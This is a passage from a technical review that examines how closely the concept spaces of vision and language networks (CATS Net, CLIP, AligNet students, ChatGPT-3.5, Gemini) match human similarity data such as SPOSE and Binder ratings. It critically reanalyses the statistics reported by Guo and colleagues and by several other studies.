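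In the final set, the highest correlation between any two properties was 0.36, compared with 0.64 for pictures chosen at random. The set included robots, plush toys, plants, fire and human organs. The researchers could then leave each property out of a regression and measure how far R² fell, which showed how much that property explained that the other four didn't. When people rated how animate each object was, being alive and having agency each explained significantly more on their own than being unpredictable did. In the brain data, every property except being alive explained a significant amount of the variation.

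The same approach could test a concept space with items such as a plush dog, which looks like an animal but is an artificial object, or a starfish, which is an animal but looks little like most others. If a network groups the plush dog with dogs and people group it with toys, the network and people disagree about what makes something an animal, even if they agree closely on ordinary dogs and hammers.

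## CATS Net: a comparison with both human models, examined in detail

Guo and colleagues compared CATS Net with both SPOSE and derived Binder vectors. They concluded that a network trained only to classify photographs had formed "a concept space similar to human conceptual organization". Their results support a weaker claim, because any one trained network resembles the human spaces only weakly, and most of the reported agreement appears after averaging 30 networks.

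### How the network learns its concept vectors

CATS Net uses ResNet50, already trained to recognise the same 1,000 ImageNet categories, to turn each photograph into 2,048 features. A task-solving module with three layers of weights turns these features into a yes or no. A second module, called concept abstraction, takes a category's vector of twenty numbers and computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each feature and for each unit in the task-solving module's two hidden layers of 100 units. The network multiplies the value of each feature and hidden unit by its gate.

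For example, if four features have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and are multiplied by gates of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0, the next layer receives 0.9, 0.2, 1.5 and 0. The vector for "seashore" therefore makes the network rely on different features of a photograph than the vector for "lifeboat" does.

Each category begins with a random vector. Half of the photographs are paired with the right category's vector, and the correct answer is yes. The other half are paired with a randomly chosen wrong one, and the correct answer is no. The program adjusts only the weights in one pass through the data and only the vectors in the next, and it stops after five passes. The researchers trained 30 networks from different random starts. On new photographs, accuracy ranged from 86% to 100% across categories, compared with 50% for guessing.

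High accuracy on this task doesn't require telling similar categories apart. The wrong vector can come from any of 999 other categories, so a photograph of a tench, which is a fish, rarely comes with the vector for another fish. A network that confused each category only with 20 similar ones would get all the "yes" cases right and only 2% of the "no" cases wrong, for an accuracy of 99%.

Accuracy on the task also doesn't depend much on how the vectors are arranged. When Guo and colleagues kept the random starting vectors fixed and trained only the weights, accuracy was 94.4%, about two percentage points below the usual version. Fixed word vectors, whose arrangement comes from human language, did nearly a point worse than the fixed random ones. The arrangement mattered much more when each module had one layer instead of three. Accuracy was then 79.3% with fixed random vectors and 95.4% with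 learned ones. But the comparison with people used the three-layer version, which can do well with almost any arrangement and whose vectors may keep much of their random starting arrangement.

### How much the 30 networks have in common

The comparison used the 332 concepts that remained after matching ImageNet with THINGS, and Pearson distances in every space:

| Compared with | Average of 30 RDMs | Single networks (95% interval for their mean) |
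|---|---|---|
| SPOSE49 | 0.29 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Derived Binder vectors | 0.14 | 0.03–0.04 |

All these results are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.065 means that the ranks in a network's RDM account for only 0.4% of the variation in the ranks in SPOSE's. The reported effect size implies that the 30 correlations with SPOSE had a standard deviation of about 0.014, so probably no single network came close to 0.29.

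The averaging formula explains the gap and gives an estimate of how far the networks agree with each other. Rearranged, it is

a = (k × (r / r_average)² − 1) / (k − 1)

where k is the number of networks, r is their mean correlation with the human RDM, and a is their mean correlation with each other. For SPOSE, with r at 0.065, this gives (30 × (0.065/0.29)² − 1)/29, or about 0.02. For the Binder vectors, with r at 0.035, it gives about 0.03. The two estimates describe the same 30 networks and should be equal, and they are as close as the rounding of the published figures allows. The same rounding means that the true value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.05.

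On this estimate, only 2–3% of the variation in one network's distances is common to all the networks, and the rest differs from one random start to the next. The common part may still resemble human similarity structure fairly well. If the distances were averaged over unlimited networks, their correlation with SPOSE would approach r/√a, or about 0.5. So training seems to produce some structure like SPOSE's, but a single network contains very little of it.

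Guo and colleagues released their code, so researchers could replace the estimate with a measurement by correlating the RDMs of all 435 pairs of networks. They could also correlate each network's final RDM with that of its starting vectors to see how much of the disagreement is left over from the random start.

One published result seems to contradict the estimate. Guo and colleagues trained 100 pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection with 100 categories, and report that the two members of a pair correlated at 0.35 on average. However, the reported t value of 3.83 doesn't fit. With 100 pairs, it puts the average 0.383 standard deviations above zero, which implies a standard deviation of 0.91. Because correlations must lie between −1 and 1, the largest standard deviation possible with an average of 0.35 is 0.94, and reaching it would require every correlation to be exactly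 −1 or 1. At least one of the two reported figures is probably wrong or describes something else. Even if 0.35 is right, it comes from different images and categories.

Chen, Guo and Yu (2023), in *Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication*, used the same kind of gating in an earlier version of the network. They remarked that the learned vectors are closely tied to the individual network and so may vary between networks, which gives some reason to expect disagreement.

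It's also unclear how much of the shared structure comes from ResNet50. Guo and colleagues control for its features in a further comparison with the Binder vectors, but not in the comparison with SPOSE.

### The agreement between SPOSE and the derived Binder vectors

The third correlation in the chart of the three RDMs, 0.24, must be between SPOSE and the derived Binder vectors, because the other two are CATS Net's correlations with SPOSE and Binder. The averaged networks therefore match SPOSE slightly better than the Binder vectors do.

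This would be more impressive if someone had shown that Binder vectors derived from the attributes' names resemble people's ratings. Without that evidence, the vectors may not be a good measure of how people organise objects. The low agreement with SPOSE may be due to how these vectors were derived, or to a real difference between rating attributes and choosing the odd one out. Comparing SPOSE with the rated vectors for the 155 objects in both collections would help decide between these explanations.

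The three correlations also show how much the two results overlap. Controlling for the Binder RDM lowers the averaged networks' correlation with SPOSE only from 0.29 to 0.27, while controlling for SPOSE lowers their correlation with Binder from 0.14 to 0.08. The SPOSE result therefore depends little on Binder. It is also the better evidence of agreement with people, because SPOSE is derived from people's choices. The Binder result shows weak agreement with a word embedding.

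### Testing the dimension labels

To label CATS Net's dimensions, the researchers correlated each SPOSE dimension with all 20 dimensions of a network and kept the highest correlation. They counted it as significant if it exceeded 0.107, the usual 5% threshold for a single correlation over this many objects.

The best of 20 correlations will exceed the 0.107 threshold much more than 5% of the time. The 5% covers both positive and negative correlations, so an unrelated dimension has a 97.5% chance of staying below 0.107. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.975²⁰, or 60%, so there is a 40% chance of at least one false match. About 12 of the 30 networks would pass by luck. If strong negative correlations counted too, the chance of a false match would be 64%.

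Guo and colleagues highlight four of the 49 SPOSE dimensions:

| SPOSE dimension | Average best match | Networks above 0.107 |
|---|---|---|
| Metal/tool | 0.27 | 30 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 30 |
| Long/thin | 0.18 | 29 |
| Food | 0.18 | 28 |
| Expected by chance | 0.10 | 12 |

All four averages are clearly better than chance, since a 5% threshold that allows for choosing the best of 20 would be about 0.15. But a correlation of 0.18 means the network's dimension accounts for only 3% of the variation in SPOSE's food dimension, and even for metal/tool the figure is under 8%. That's too little to justify calling the matching network dimensions "food" or "tool" dimensions. The procedure also allows one network dimension to be the best match for metal/tool, furniture and long/thin at once, which could happen if that dimension merely separated artifacts from animals.

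CATS Net's vectors go straight into a linear layer, so the direction of their axes is largely arbitrary and there is little reason to expect single dimensions to match. The space as a whole may contain much more information about food or metal than any one axis does. If the axes are uncorrelated and point in random directions, the best of the 20 single-axis correlations will average about 0.42 times the correlation for the best weighted combination of all 20. The metal/tool result would then correspond to a combined correlation of about 0.65, which would explain 42% of the variation. The food result would correspond to 17%, compared with 6% by chance. This estimate is rough, but a regression tested on held-out objects could check it and might give a stronger result than the published one.

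They also tested the dimensions by giving a trained network vectors with a single 1 and nineteen 0s and counting how often it output "yes" for photographs from five broad groups, such as mammals and other animals. The outputs were more selective than before training. But 1,000 random points in the trained space also produced more selective outputs than a random baseline, so selectivity doesn't single out the 20 axes as meaningful.

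### The claim about abstract dimensions

CATS Net's RDMs also correlate significantly with RDMs built from Binder's spatial, temporal and emotional attributes alone. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the network captures abstract dimensions, although it was trained only on photographs.

A correlation with the temporal attributes may reflect shape rather than time. Binder's raters judged how long an event lasts, but the derived vectors use only the names "time", "duration", "long" and "short". In ordinary text, "long" and "short" also describe the visible length of objects such as snakes and pencils.

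Some of the groups are also too small for Pearson distance. The researchers excluded the cognition domain because it has only one attribute, but Pearson distance doesn't work with two attributes either. Their chart seems to include the three domains that have two, since it covers 11 domains and 11 of Binder's 14 have more than one attribute.

It is also unclear which objects the chart covers. The caption's title refers to ImageNet, but its text refers to the 95 objects from the brain study, which are animals, small objects that people handle, and large objects. If the chart uses those 95, a network that only separates the three groups could correlate with almost any set of attributes, because texts describe animals and furniture differently in nearly every respect. For instance, the emotional attributes include "fearful", which is probably closer to the names of animals than to "sofa".

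The result doesn't support the claim without a test that replaces the attribute names with random words. Elsewhere, Guo and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say that CATS Net is mainly limited to concrete things with a visible form. A press article on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website, *Chinese Researchers Create Neural Network for Modeling Human Concept Formation* (2026), goes further and describes concepts formed from data "like sight and sound", but the network wasn't trained on sound.

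### Why "high-consensus" networks might fit better

A clustering program divided the 30 networks by the similarity of their RDMs into two groups, which Guo and colleagues call "high-consensus" (14 networks) and "low-consensus" (16 networks). The high-consensus group's correlation with the Binder vectors was higher by 0.11, and its correlation with brain activity was higher by 0.02. Guo and colleagues suggest that networks and brains converge on similar solutions because they face similar constraints.

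The gap of 0.11 probably comes from the 95 objects in the brain study, where averaging over 100 sets of relearned vectors removes much of the noise within each network. It can't come from the 332 concepts. On those, the networks' correlations with Binder averaged about 0.035 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and a gap of 0.11 between two groups of this size would require a standard deviation of at least 0.055.

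A simpler explanation is that some networks are noisier than others. Suppose every network's RDM combines the same structure with random noise, and that structure correlates with a human RDM at 0.40. If the structure makes up 36% of the RDM variance in one group of networks and 16% in another, the networks correlate with the human RDM at √0.36 × 0.40 = 0.24 in the first group and √0.16 × 0.40 = 0.16 in the second. Networks within the first group correlate with each other at 0.36, and those within the second at 0.16. The first group's networks agree more with each other and with people, even though all the networks have learned the same structure.

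Researchers can test this explanation. If the groups differ only in noise, the ratio between their scores should be the same in every comparison. The overall brain correlation was 0.04, so a gap of 0.02 means that the two groups scored roughly 0.05 and 0.03. With the same ratio, the Binder correlations would be about 0.28 and 0.17. A very different ratio would suggest that the groups had learned different structures. Researchers could also check whether the low-consensus networks resemble each other more than they resemble the other group. If they do, there may be two stable solutions, one more human-like than the other. If they don't, the low-consensus networks may just be noisy.

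The result is weak evidence of convergence between networks and brains. All 30 networks have the same architecture, training images and ResNet50 features, so what they have in common may come from any of these.

### Comparison with brain scans

The brain data came from 26 Mandarin speakers who named pictures of the 95 objects aloud in a scanner. The main comparison was with the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects:

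| Compared with the brain region | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.007 |
| CATS Net's concept vectors | 0.04 |
| SPOSE49 | 0.056 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.25 |

CATS Net's result is about 70% of SPOSE's, which is respectable for vectors learned without any human similarity judgements. It's also about a sixth of the noise ceiling. The formula for this ceiling also allows for disagreement between the 30 networks, so the ceiling doesn't limit every model. SPOSE, as a single fixed space, would have a higher ceiling.

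The 0.04 is a partial correlation, calculated after removing the influence of the ResNet50 features, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the concept vectors go beyond ordinary visual features. But the ResNet50 features correlated with the brain region at only 0.007, so there was almost no influence to remove. The result does show that the match doesn't come from the distances between these particular features, but other visual properties, such as outline or texture, could still explain it. An earlier layer of ResNet50 or another vision network might represent those properties better.

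The researchers also analysed animals, small objects and large objects separately, which is a sensible way to check whether the match also holds within each group. The significance test treats only the networks as a sample, so the result may not hold for new people or new objects.

A second brain comparison examined the gates. The first layer of the concept-abstraction module correlated at 0.02 with the semantic-control network, a set of brain areas thought to select the knowledge about a thing that is relevant at the moment. It correlated at 0.01 with the multiple-demand network, which is active in many kinds of difficult task. The difference is statistically significant, but both correlations are very small. The researchers did not remove the influence of the ResNet50 features here, because they reasoned that the semantic-control network regulates access to information and doesn't represent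 visual content.

This match isn't enough to show that the gates work like the semantic-control network. CATS Net computes its gates from the concept vectors, so the two have related geometries, and the match may come from the concepts instead of the gating. Controlling for the concept vectors' RDM would test this. A better test would have people use different knowledge about the same object, such as its weight on one trial and its colour on the next, because naming pictures requires little of that kind of selection.

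### Using human vectors as inputs

CATS Net can also use vectors that it didn't learn. In one test on CIFAR-100, the researchers trained it on 99 categories with fixed word vectors, then gave it the word vector for the remaining category. It had never trained on photographs of that category, but its average accuracy in classifying whether images belonged to it was 75%. In a similar test with SPOSE vectors and 100 categories from THINGS, the average was 70%, with much more variation between categories. The two tests used different images, so they don't show that word vectors work better than SPOSE vectors.

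Another test used vectors from a second CATS Net. A "teacher" learned all 100 categories and a "student" learned 99. A separate network then learned to translate the teacher's vectors for those 99 categories into the student's. Given the translated vector for the missing category, the student was right 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the two networks' vectors contain related information. But the translator had ten hidden layers and could reshape the space considerably, so the student could have done this well even if the distances between categories differed in the two networks.

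The same applies to the human vectors. These tests show that CATS Net can learn a mapping from a human concept space to image features and extend it to a new category, but not that the vectors it learns for itself resemble human ones. Guo and colleagues' evidence for that resemblance is a correlation of 0.24 between learned vectors and word vectors on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues reported 0.341 for the earlier network, but they compared the word vectors with a tree of clusters built from the learned vectors. Such a tree smooths out small differences between pairs, so the two figures aren't comparable.

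As in the main task, the network could reach 75% accuracy by learning only roughly which group a category belongs to. If "apple" is the missing category, testing its vector only on photographs of apples, pears and oranges would show whether the network had learned anything more specific.

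## How far vision networks agree with human similarity dimensions

CATS Net's correlations with SPOSE are low by the standards of vision networks. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 networks with vectors fitted to people's odd-one-out choices for all 1,854 THINGS objects. The correlation between RDMs was about 0.4 for most networks trained on labelled photographs and about 0.5 for versions of CLIP. A single copy of CATS Net reached 0.06 to 0.07, although on fewer objects and with a different type of correlation. Other studies have examined what produces the higher correlations, and whether they reflect broad categories or finer distinctions.

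### Training matters more than size

The odd-one-out task makes it easy to compare many networks, since a network's choice is the photograph left out of its most similar pair. *Human alignment of neural network representations* compared a wide range of networks this way in 2022, using cosine similarity. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time, and the noise ceiling is 67%.

Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately agreed with people hardly any more than the others did (r = 0.10). Adding more weights didn't help, and different architectures trained in the same way agreed with people about equally well. But when the researchers kept the architecture fixed and changed the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, the level of agreement changed substantially.

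The loss function also mattered for self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph and dissimilar vectors to different photographs. Barlow Twins and VICReg use only the matching versions. They did better on ImageNet than SimCLR and MoCo-v2 but agreed with people less.

Networks trained on captions, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, generally agreed with people most. These networks differ from ImageNet classifiers in several ways at once, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Captions may not be essential, because a very large classifier trained without them, on labels from Google's private JFT-3B collection, was among the best networks. Networks trained on EcoSet, whose categories were chosen to resemble human experience more closely, agreed with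 people less than ImageNet networks did.

Scores for more recent networks are surprisingly inconsistent. Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), and *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* both report odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS:

| Network | How it learns | Colin and colleagues | *Aligning machine and human visual representations* |
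|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 50.6% | 34.9% |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 41.9% | 51.2% |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 43.3% | – |
| SigLIP | captions | 40.8% | 43.2% |
| CLIP | captions | 50.7% | – |

The ordinary classifier scores well above DINOv2 in one set of figures and barely above chance in the other. Two networks with the same name may have been trained differently, and researchers can take the vectors from different layers or compare them by dot product instead of cosine. The scores are therefore useful for comparing networks within a study, but not for ranking them across studies. None of these recent networks comes close to the noise ceiling without further fitting.

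### What a linear transformation can recover

To find out how much closer reweighting could bring networks to people, *Human alignment of neural network representations* multiplied each network's vectors by a table of weights, W, fitted to make people's choices as probable as possible. The researchers tested the result on objects left out of the fitting.

The best networks then reached 60–61.5%, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling. VICE, the successor to SPOSE, reached about 64%. The weights also improved the networks' agreement with two other datasets, in which people had arranged photographs on a screen by similarity. So the transformation captured something about how people judge similarity that isn't specific to one task.

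More training data may not close the remaining gap. The caption networks were trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but their scores after the transformation were nearly the same.

The researchers also sorted the trials by the VICE dimension that best explained why two of the objects belonged together. They kept only trials that VICE predicted correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. Networks did well on trials about food and animals and worse on those about sport or royalty. ImageNet networks did particularly badly on sport. Caption networks were among the worst on vehicles before the transformation, but after it they were among the best on almost every dimension. Their original representations evidently contained the information about vehicles but gave it too little weight.

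Regression gave similar results. Most networks predicted the most important human dimensions with an R² above 0.7, but the fit got worse for less important ones. Few objects have high values on a minor dimension, so the regression has few examples to learn from. A poor fit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network represents objects like crowns and thrones poorly. Mahner and colleagues note the same problem in their own regressions and correct for it.

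### The same choice for different reasons

A linear transformation shows what information can be extracted from a network's vectors, but not what determines the network's own similarities. To study the latter, Mahner and colleagues treated the image classifier VGG-16 as a participant. They computed its odd-one-out choices for 20 million random triplets of photographs, using dot products between activations. They fitted VICE to these choices and, separately, to 4.7 million human ones, with the same rules against negative values and unnecessary dimensions. This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

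Two raters labelled each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or VGG-16. They agreed on 82% of the dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. The human dimensions were predominantly semantic, while more of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. About 7% of the human dimensions and 9% of the network's were unclear.

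The same visual bias appeared in four other networks, including CLIP, where it was weaker. It was stronger in VGG-16's earlier layers than in the second-to-last layer used for the main comparison. People had been told to focus on the object, but these instructions probably don't explain the bias. When the researchers asked a new group to consider the entire image, its choices matched those of an object-focused group about as consistently as choices within the object-focused group matched each other.

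To find out what the network's dimensions responded to, Mahner and colleagues trained a regression to predict them from VGG-16's activations. It worked well, with an R² above 0.75 for every dimension, so they could calculate a dimension's value for any new image. They used this in three tests:

- They made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that contributed most to a dimension.
- They used an image generator to produce pictures with very high values on a dimension.
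- They edited photographs, for instance by turning a white toilet black, making bottles more curved or changing the background around a manhole.

The generated pictures looked as the dimensions' names suggested, and the edits largely changed the expected dimensions. But these tests can miss a mismatch with people. For example, the "animal" dimension had high values for cages, which became clear only in a direct comparison with the human dimensions. Similarly, a dimension that seemed to mean "string" had high values for other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

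They then measured which dimensions mattered for each choice by removing one at a time and recalculating the probabilities. In this invented example, people and a network have the same two dimensions, but with different weights:

| Object | People: food | People: green | Network: food | Network: green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lettuce | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| broccoli | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| brick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

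In both spaces, lettuce and broccoli have a similarity of 4.25, and the brick has a similarity of 0 to each. The softmax gives the brick a 97% chance of being the odd one out. For people, removing "food" lowers this to 39%, while removing "green" lowers it only to 96%. For the network, the effects are reversed. If a carrot replaces the broccoli, people will still pick the brick 96% of the time, but the network's probability falls to 39%, slightly better than guessing.

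Mahner and colleagues did this calculation for 10 million triplets. Semantic dimensions were most often decisive for people, and visual or mixed ones for VGG-16. The difference was larger than the counts of dimensions alone would suggest. The two similarity tables can therefore correlate at 0.55 overall even if people and the network make their choices for different reasons. Still, the correlation reflects many dimensions rather than a few chance matches, since it took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the similarity structure it shared with people.

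### Matching objects without their names

RSA assumes that the network's representation of a dog corresponds to the human one, then measures how well the distances agree. Takahashi and colleagues removed the names and tried to match the objects using the distances alone. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) had already used this method to compare people's colour similarities with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

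The Gromov–Wasserstein distance between two spaces is

GWD = min over Γ of Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where D_ij is the distance between objects i and j in the human space and D′_kl the distance between objects k and l in the network's. Γ_ik is the weight that the matching gives to pairing human object i with network object k. If i is paired with k and j with l, the cost depends on how much the distance between i and j differs from the distance between k and l. The best matching is the one with the lowest total cost.

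The earlier example of six objects on a line shows how this differs from RSA. The network and people differed only in that the cow and horse had swapped places, and the rank correlation was 0.93. The squared differences over the 15 pairs add up to 128 if we match the objects by name, but to 0 if we match each cow with the other side's horse, so the method would choose the swapped matching. Four of the six objects would have the right partner, a matching rate of 67%, but all six would have a partner in the right category.

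With 1,854 objects, there are far too many possible matchings to try. Takahashi and colleagues ran 500 searches from random starting points for each network and kept the matching with the lowest cost. They counted right categories using 20 of the broad groups in THINGS, such as animals and furniture:

| Training | Correlation in RSA | Right object, best networks | Right category, best networks |
|---|---|---|---|
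| Images with captions (CLIP) | about 0.5 | about 20% | about 50% |
| Labelled images | about 0.4 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Images alone (SimCLR, SEER) | about 0.4 | chance | chance |

Random guessing would match an object correctly 1 time in 1,854, or 0.05% of the time. One version of CLIP reached 26.2%, or about 486 objects, and many of its mistakes confused objects with similar meanings. This is much stronger evidence of fine-grained agreement than an RSA correlation of 0.5, because a network that encoded only categories could match an object to the right group but would be at chance within it.

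Labels made a large difference even when the architecture and images stayed the same. Versions of SimCLR performed at chance after learning from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, but two of them reached about 10% after further training on the labels. Takahashi and colleagues attribute this difference to linguistic information. That seems plausible for CLIP, which learns from sentences, but less so for an ImageNet classifier, whose labels are just numbers. They group photographs of tench together and photographs of goldfish together, but don't indicate that both are fish.

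A failed match is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the search may have settled on a poor solution. Most of the networks trained with labels or captions, including some versions of CLIP, were also at chance in the lowest-cost matching, possibly for this reason. When the researchers instead took the most accurate matching from all 500 searches, most of these networks reached about 10%, while the best self-supervised network reached 1.5%. Selecting by accuracy requires the names, so this is no longer a test without labels, but the researchers did it for every network and allowed for it when they calculated chance.

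Self-supervised networks also have more coarse structure than the table suggests. When Takahashi and colleagues clustered each network's vectors, SimCLR's clusters fitted the THINGS categories about as well as the ordinary classifiers' clusters did. Clustering requires only that animals lie near other animals, but matching without names also requires the right distances between categories, because only those distances show which cluster is the animals. SimCLR may form many of the right groups but arrange them differently.

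### Predicting attributes from images and from text

SPOSE and VICE measure how people weigh properties when they judge similarity. *Seeing What Tastes Good* instead tests whether a model's vectors contain the properties at all. It uses the 278 yes-or-no McRae features, which GPT-4o filled in for the THINGS objects, and Binder's human ratings of the 155 shared objects.

The researchers trained a separate linear formula for each attribute and tested it on objects left out of training. For the McRae features, they reported an F1 score, which combines the share of objects with the feature that were correctly identified and the share of positive predictions that were correct. They subtracted the score expected from random guesses made at the feature's usual frequency. For the Binder ratings, they reported the typical error on the 0-to-6 scale.

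| Model | Learns from | McRae score (higher is better) | Binder error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | images and captions | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| Gemma | text | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| CLIP, image side | images and captions | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| Swin-V2 | images | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa v3 | text | 45.5 | 0.68 |
| DINOv2 | images | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| fastText | text | 40.2 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP, untrained | nothing | 15.4 | 1.43 |

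Text models did slightly better on Binder's ratings, and image models with captions did about as well as the best text model on the McRae features. The differences between kinds of attribute were smaller than one might expect, and image models often did well even on features about what an object is for. Among Binder's attributes, Gemma had a lower error than SigLIP for smell (0.7 against 0.9) and for practice, meaning personal experience of using the object (0.8 against 1.0). SigLIP had a slightly lower error for dark (0.8 against 0.9).

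The ranking of text and image models depends partly on how researchers extract the vectors. The same Gemma model scored from 18.8 to 49.8 on the McRae features, depending on whether the researchers gave it single words or sentences and which layers they averaged. The researchers report the best version of each text model but always use the last layer for image models, which may favour the text models. The Binder ratings cover only 155 objects, so small differences between models on them also don't mean much.

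The study describes Swin-V2 as self-supervised, which would make its result remarkable, but the exact version it lists appears to be one that Microsoft trained to classify labelled photographs. If so, DINOv2 is the better guide to what a network can learn from images alone, and it is still ahead of fastText on both measures. Self-supervised networks can do well here and still match human similarity poorly, because a linear formula can pick out a property that has little influence on the distances.

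Errors on different Binder attributes aren't directly comparable either. "Angry" had the lowest error for most models, about 0.3, and "sound" had the highest, at 1.0 or more. Hardly any physical object is angry, so most of its ratings are probably near zero, and always predicting the average would also give a small error. Reporting R², as Turton and colleagues did for derived Binder vectors, would correct for this.

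Models can also predict an attribute from something that usually accompanies it. Nearly everything that tastes good is food, so a model that recognises food will do well on "tastes good" even if it doesn't represent taste. Across the models, features that coincided with a single broad category were generally easier to predict, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.59. Two of the image models predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, probably because photographs of tablecloths usually include a table.

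### Training a network on human similarity

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) makes networks more human-like and examines what else changes, whereas all the studies above measure networks without modifying them. AligNet, the paper's method, has three steps.

1. The researchers take a large version of SigLIP as a teacher and transform its vectors with x′ = Wx + b. They choose W and b to reproduce the probabilities that VICE gives for people's choices on THINGS. A penalty keeps W close to a table that only rescales the vectors, so that the teacher's finer distinctions survive. Its odd-one-out accuracy rises from 44.2% to 61.7%.
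2. They group the ImageNet training photographs into clusters using the transformed vectors. They then draw 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and compute the teacher's probabilities for each triplet.
3. They train other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities. A penalty on changes to a student's weights helps it keep what it has already learned.

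For a triplet in which the teacher's probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the student's are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the student's loss is

p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃)

If the teacher assigns the three objects probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student assigns a third to each, the loss is 0.30. The loss is zero only when their probabilities match exactly. The student therefore learns how uncertain the choice is, as well as which object to pick.

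Some of the improvement could come simply from copying a better network. To check this, the researchers also trained students on the original SigLIP teacher, without the human transformation. These are the correlations with people's similarity ratings from an older dataset that the teacher never saw:

| Student | Photographs compared | Before | Copying the original teacher | Copying the human-aligned teacher |
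|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | varied | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| ViT-B | same category | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DINOv2 | varied | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| DINOv2 | same category | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| SigLIP (smaller) | varied | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| SigLIP (smaller) | same category | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

For varied photographs, the human judgements raise ViT-B from 0.42 to 0.70, and the other two students gain nothing without them. Within a category, the judgements add only 0.03 to 0.06, probably because the THINGS choices include so few comparisons of that kind.

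The researchers also collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, from 473 people. On triplets from three different categories, the students' accuracy rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. That is above the 62% agreement among people, which is possible because the networks were predicting the majority's choice and individuals often differ from it. The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. The correlation between their uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 before training to about 0.5 afterwards.

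An ordinary ViT-B places lizards near some plants and fruits, probably because the images have similar textures, colours and backgrounds. After AligNet training, the model places them closer to other animals.

An intervention is needed to test whether this kind of organisation is useful, because a correlation can't show that. The students improved in 32 of 40 comparisons where they learned new categories from a single labelled photograph of each. They also did better when the test photographs came from different subgroups than the training ones, and their accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to get wrong, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. But comparing a student before and after training doesn't separate the effect of human judgements from that of learning from a larger network. AligNet students would have to outperform students of the original teacher on the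 same tasks before the gains could be credited to the human judgements.

After training, student networks that had started with very different geometries matched people about equally well. So a high correlation between one of them and SPOSE is evidence that the training worked, but not that vision networks develop human-like concepts on their own.

### Are human-like features easier to interpret?

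If a network organises objects as people do, people might also find its features easier to understand. Colin and colleagues tested this with six networks. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a network's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. In each trial, a participant saw pictures and heat maps illustrating one feature, then clicked where that feature appeared in a new photograph. They measured how interpretable a feature was by how often people clicked in the right area.

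The 228 participants scored highest with the supervised ViT-B (86%, where chance is 50%) and only 71% with DINOv2 and SigLIP. Across the six networks, interpretability correlated with odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS (0.84, p = 0.04), but not significantly with agreement on finer visual similarity (−0.41) or with ImageNet accuracy (−0.48).

Six networks are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. Without ViT-B, the correlation falls to 0.75 and is no longer significant. The scores for finer similarity also ranged only from 83.5% to 87.8%, which limits what they could predict. The scores for ViT-B and DINOv2 conflict, so another way of measuring odd-one-out accuracy might rank the six networks differently.

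The networks also differ in their training data and objectives, either of which could affect interpretability directly. AligNet's trained networks are public, so researchers could control for these differences by running the same clicking test on a network before and after AligNet training, and on a student of the original teacher. If only the human-aligned version became easier to interpret, the human judgements would be the likely reason.

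## How far language and multimodal models agree with human concept spaces

A language model can take the odd-one-out test almost as a person does, by reading the names of three objects and replying with one of them. Most researchers who study these models therefore build the concept space from the model's answers, whereas those who study vision networks mostly use activations. The answers depend on how the model represents the objects, but also on how the question is asked and how well the model follows instructions.

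### Millions of answers from two early models

Du and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged for the 66-dimension version of SPOSE. Gemini received the photographs, with instructions much like those given to people. ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't take images, so it received each object's name and a short definition. The researchers then fitted SPOSE to each model's answers, removed dimensions that nearly duplicated others, and kept the top 66 to match the human number, so the equal number of dimensions in all three spaces is not a finding.

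| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out answers | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Predicted and measured similarities of 48 objects (correlation) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

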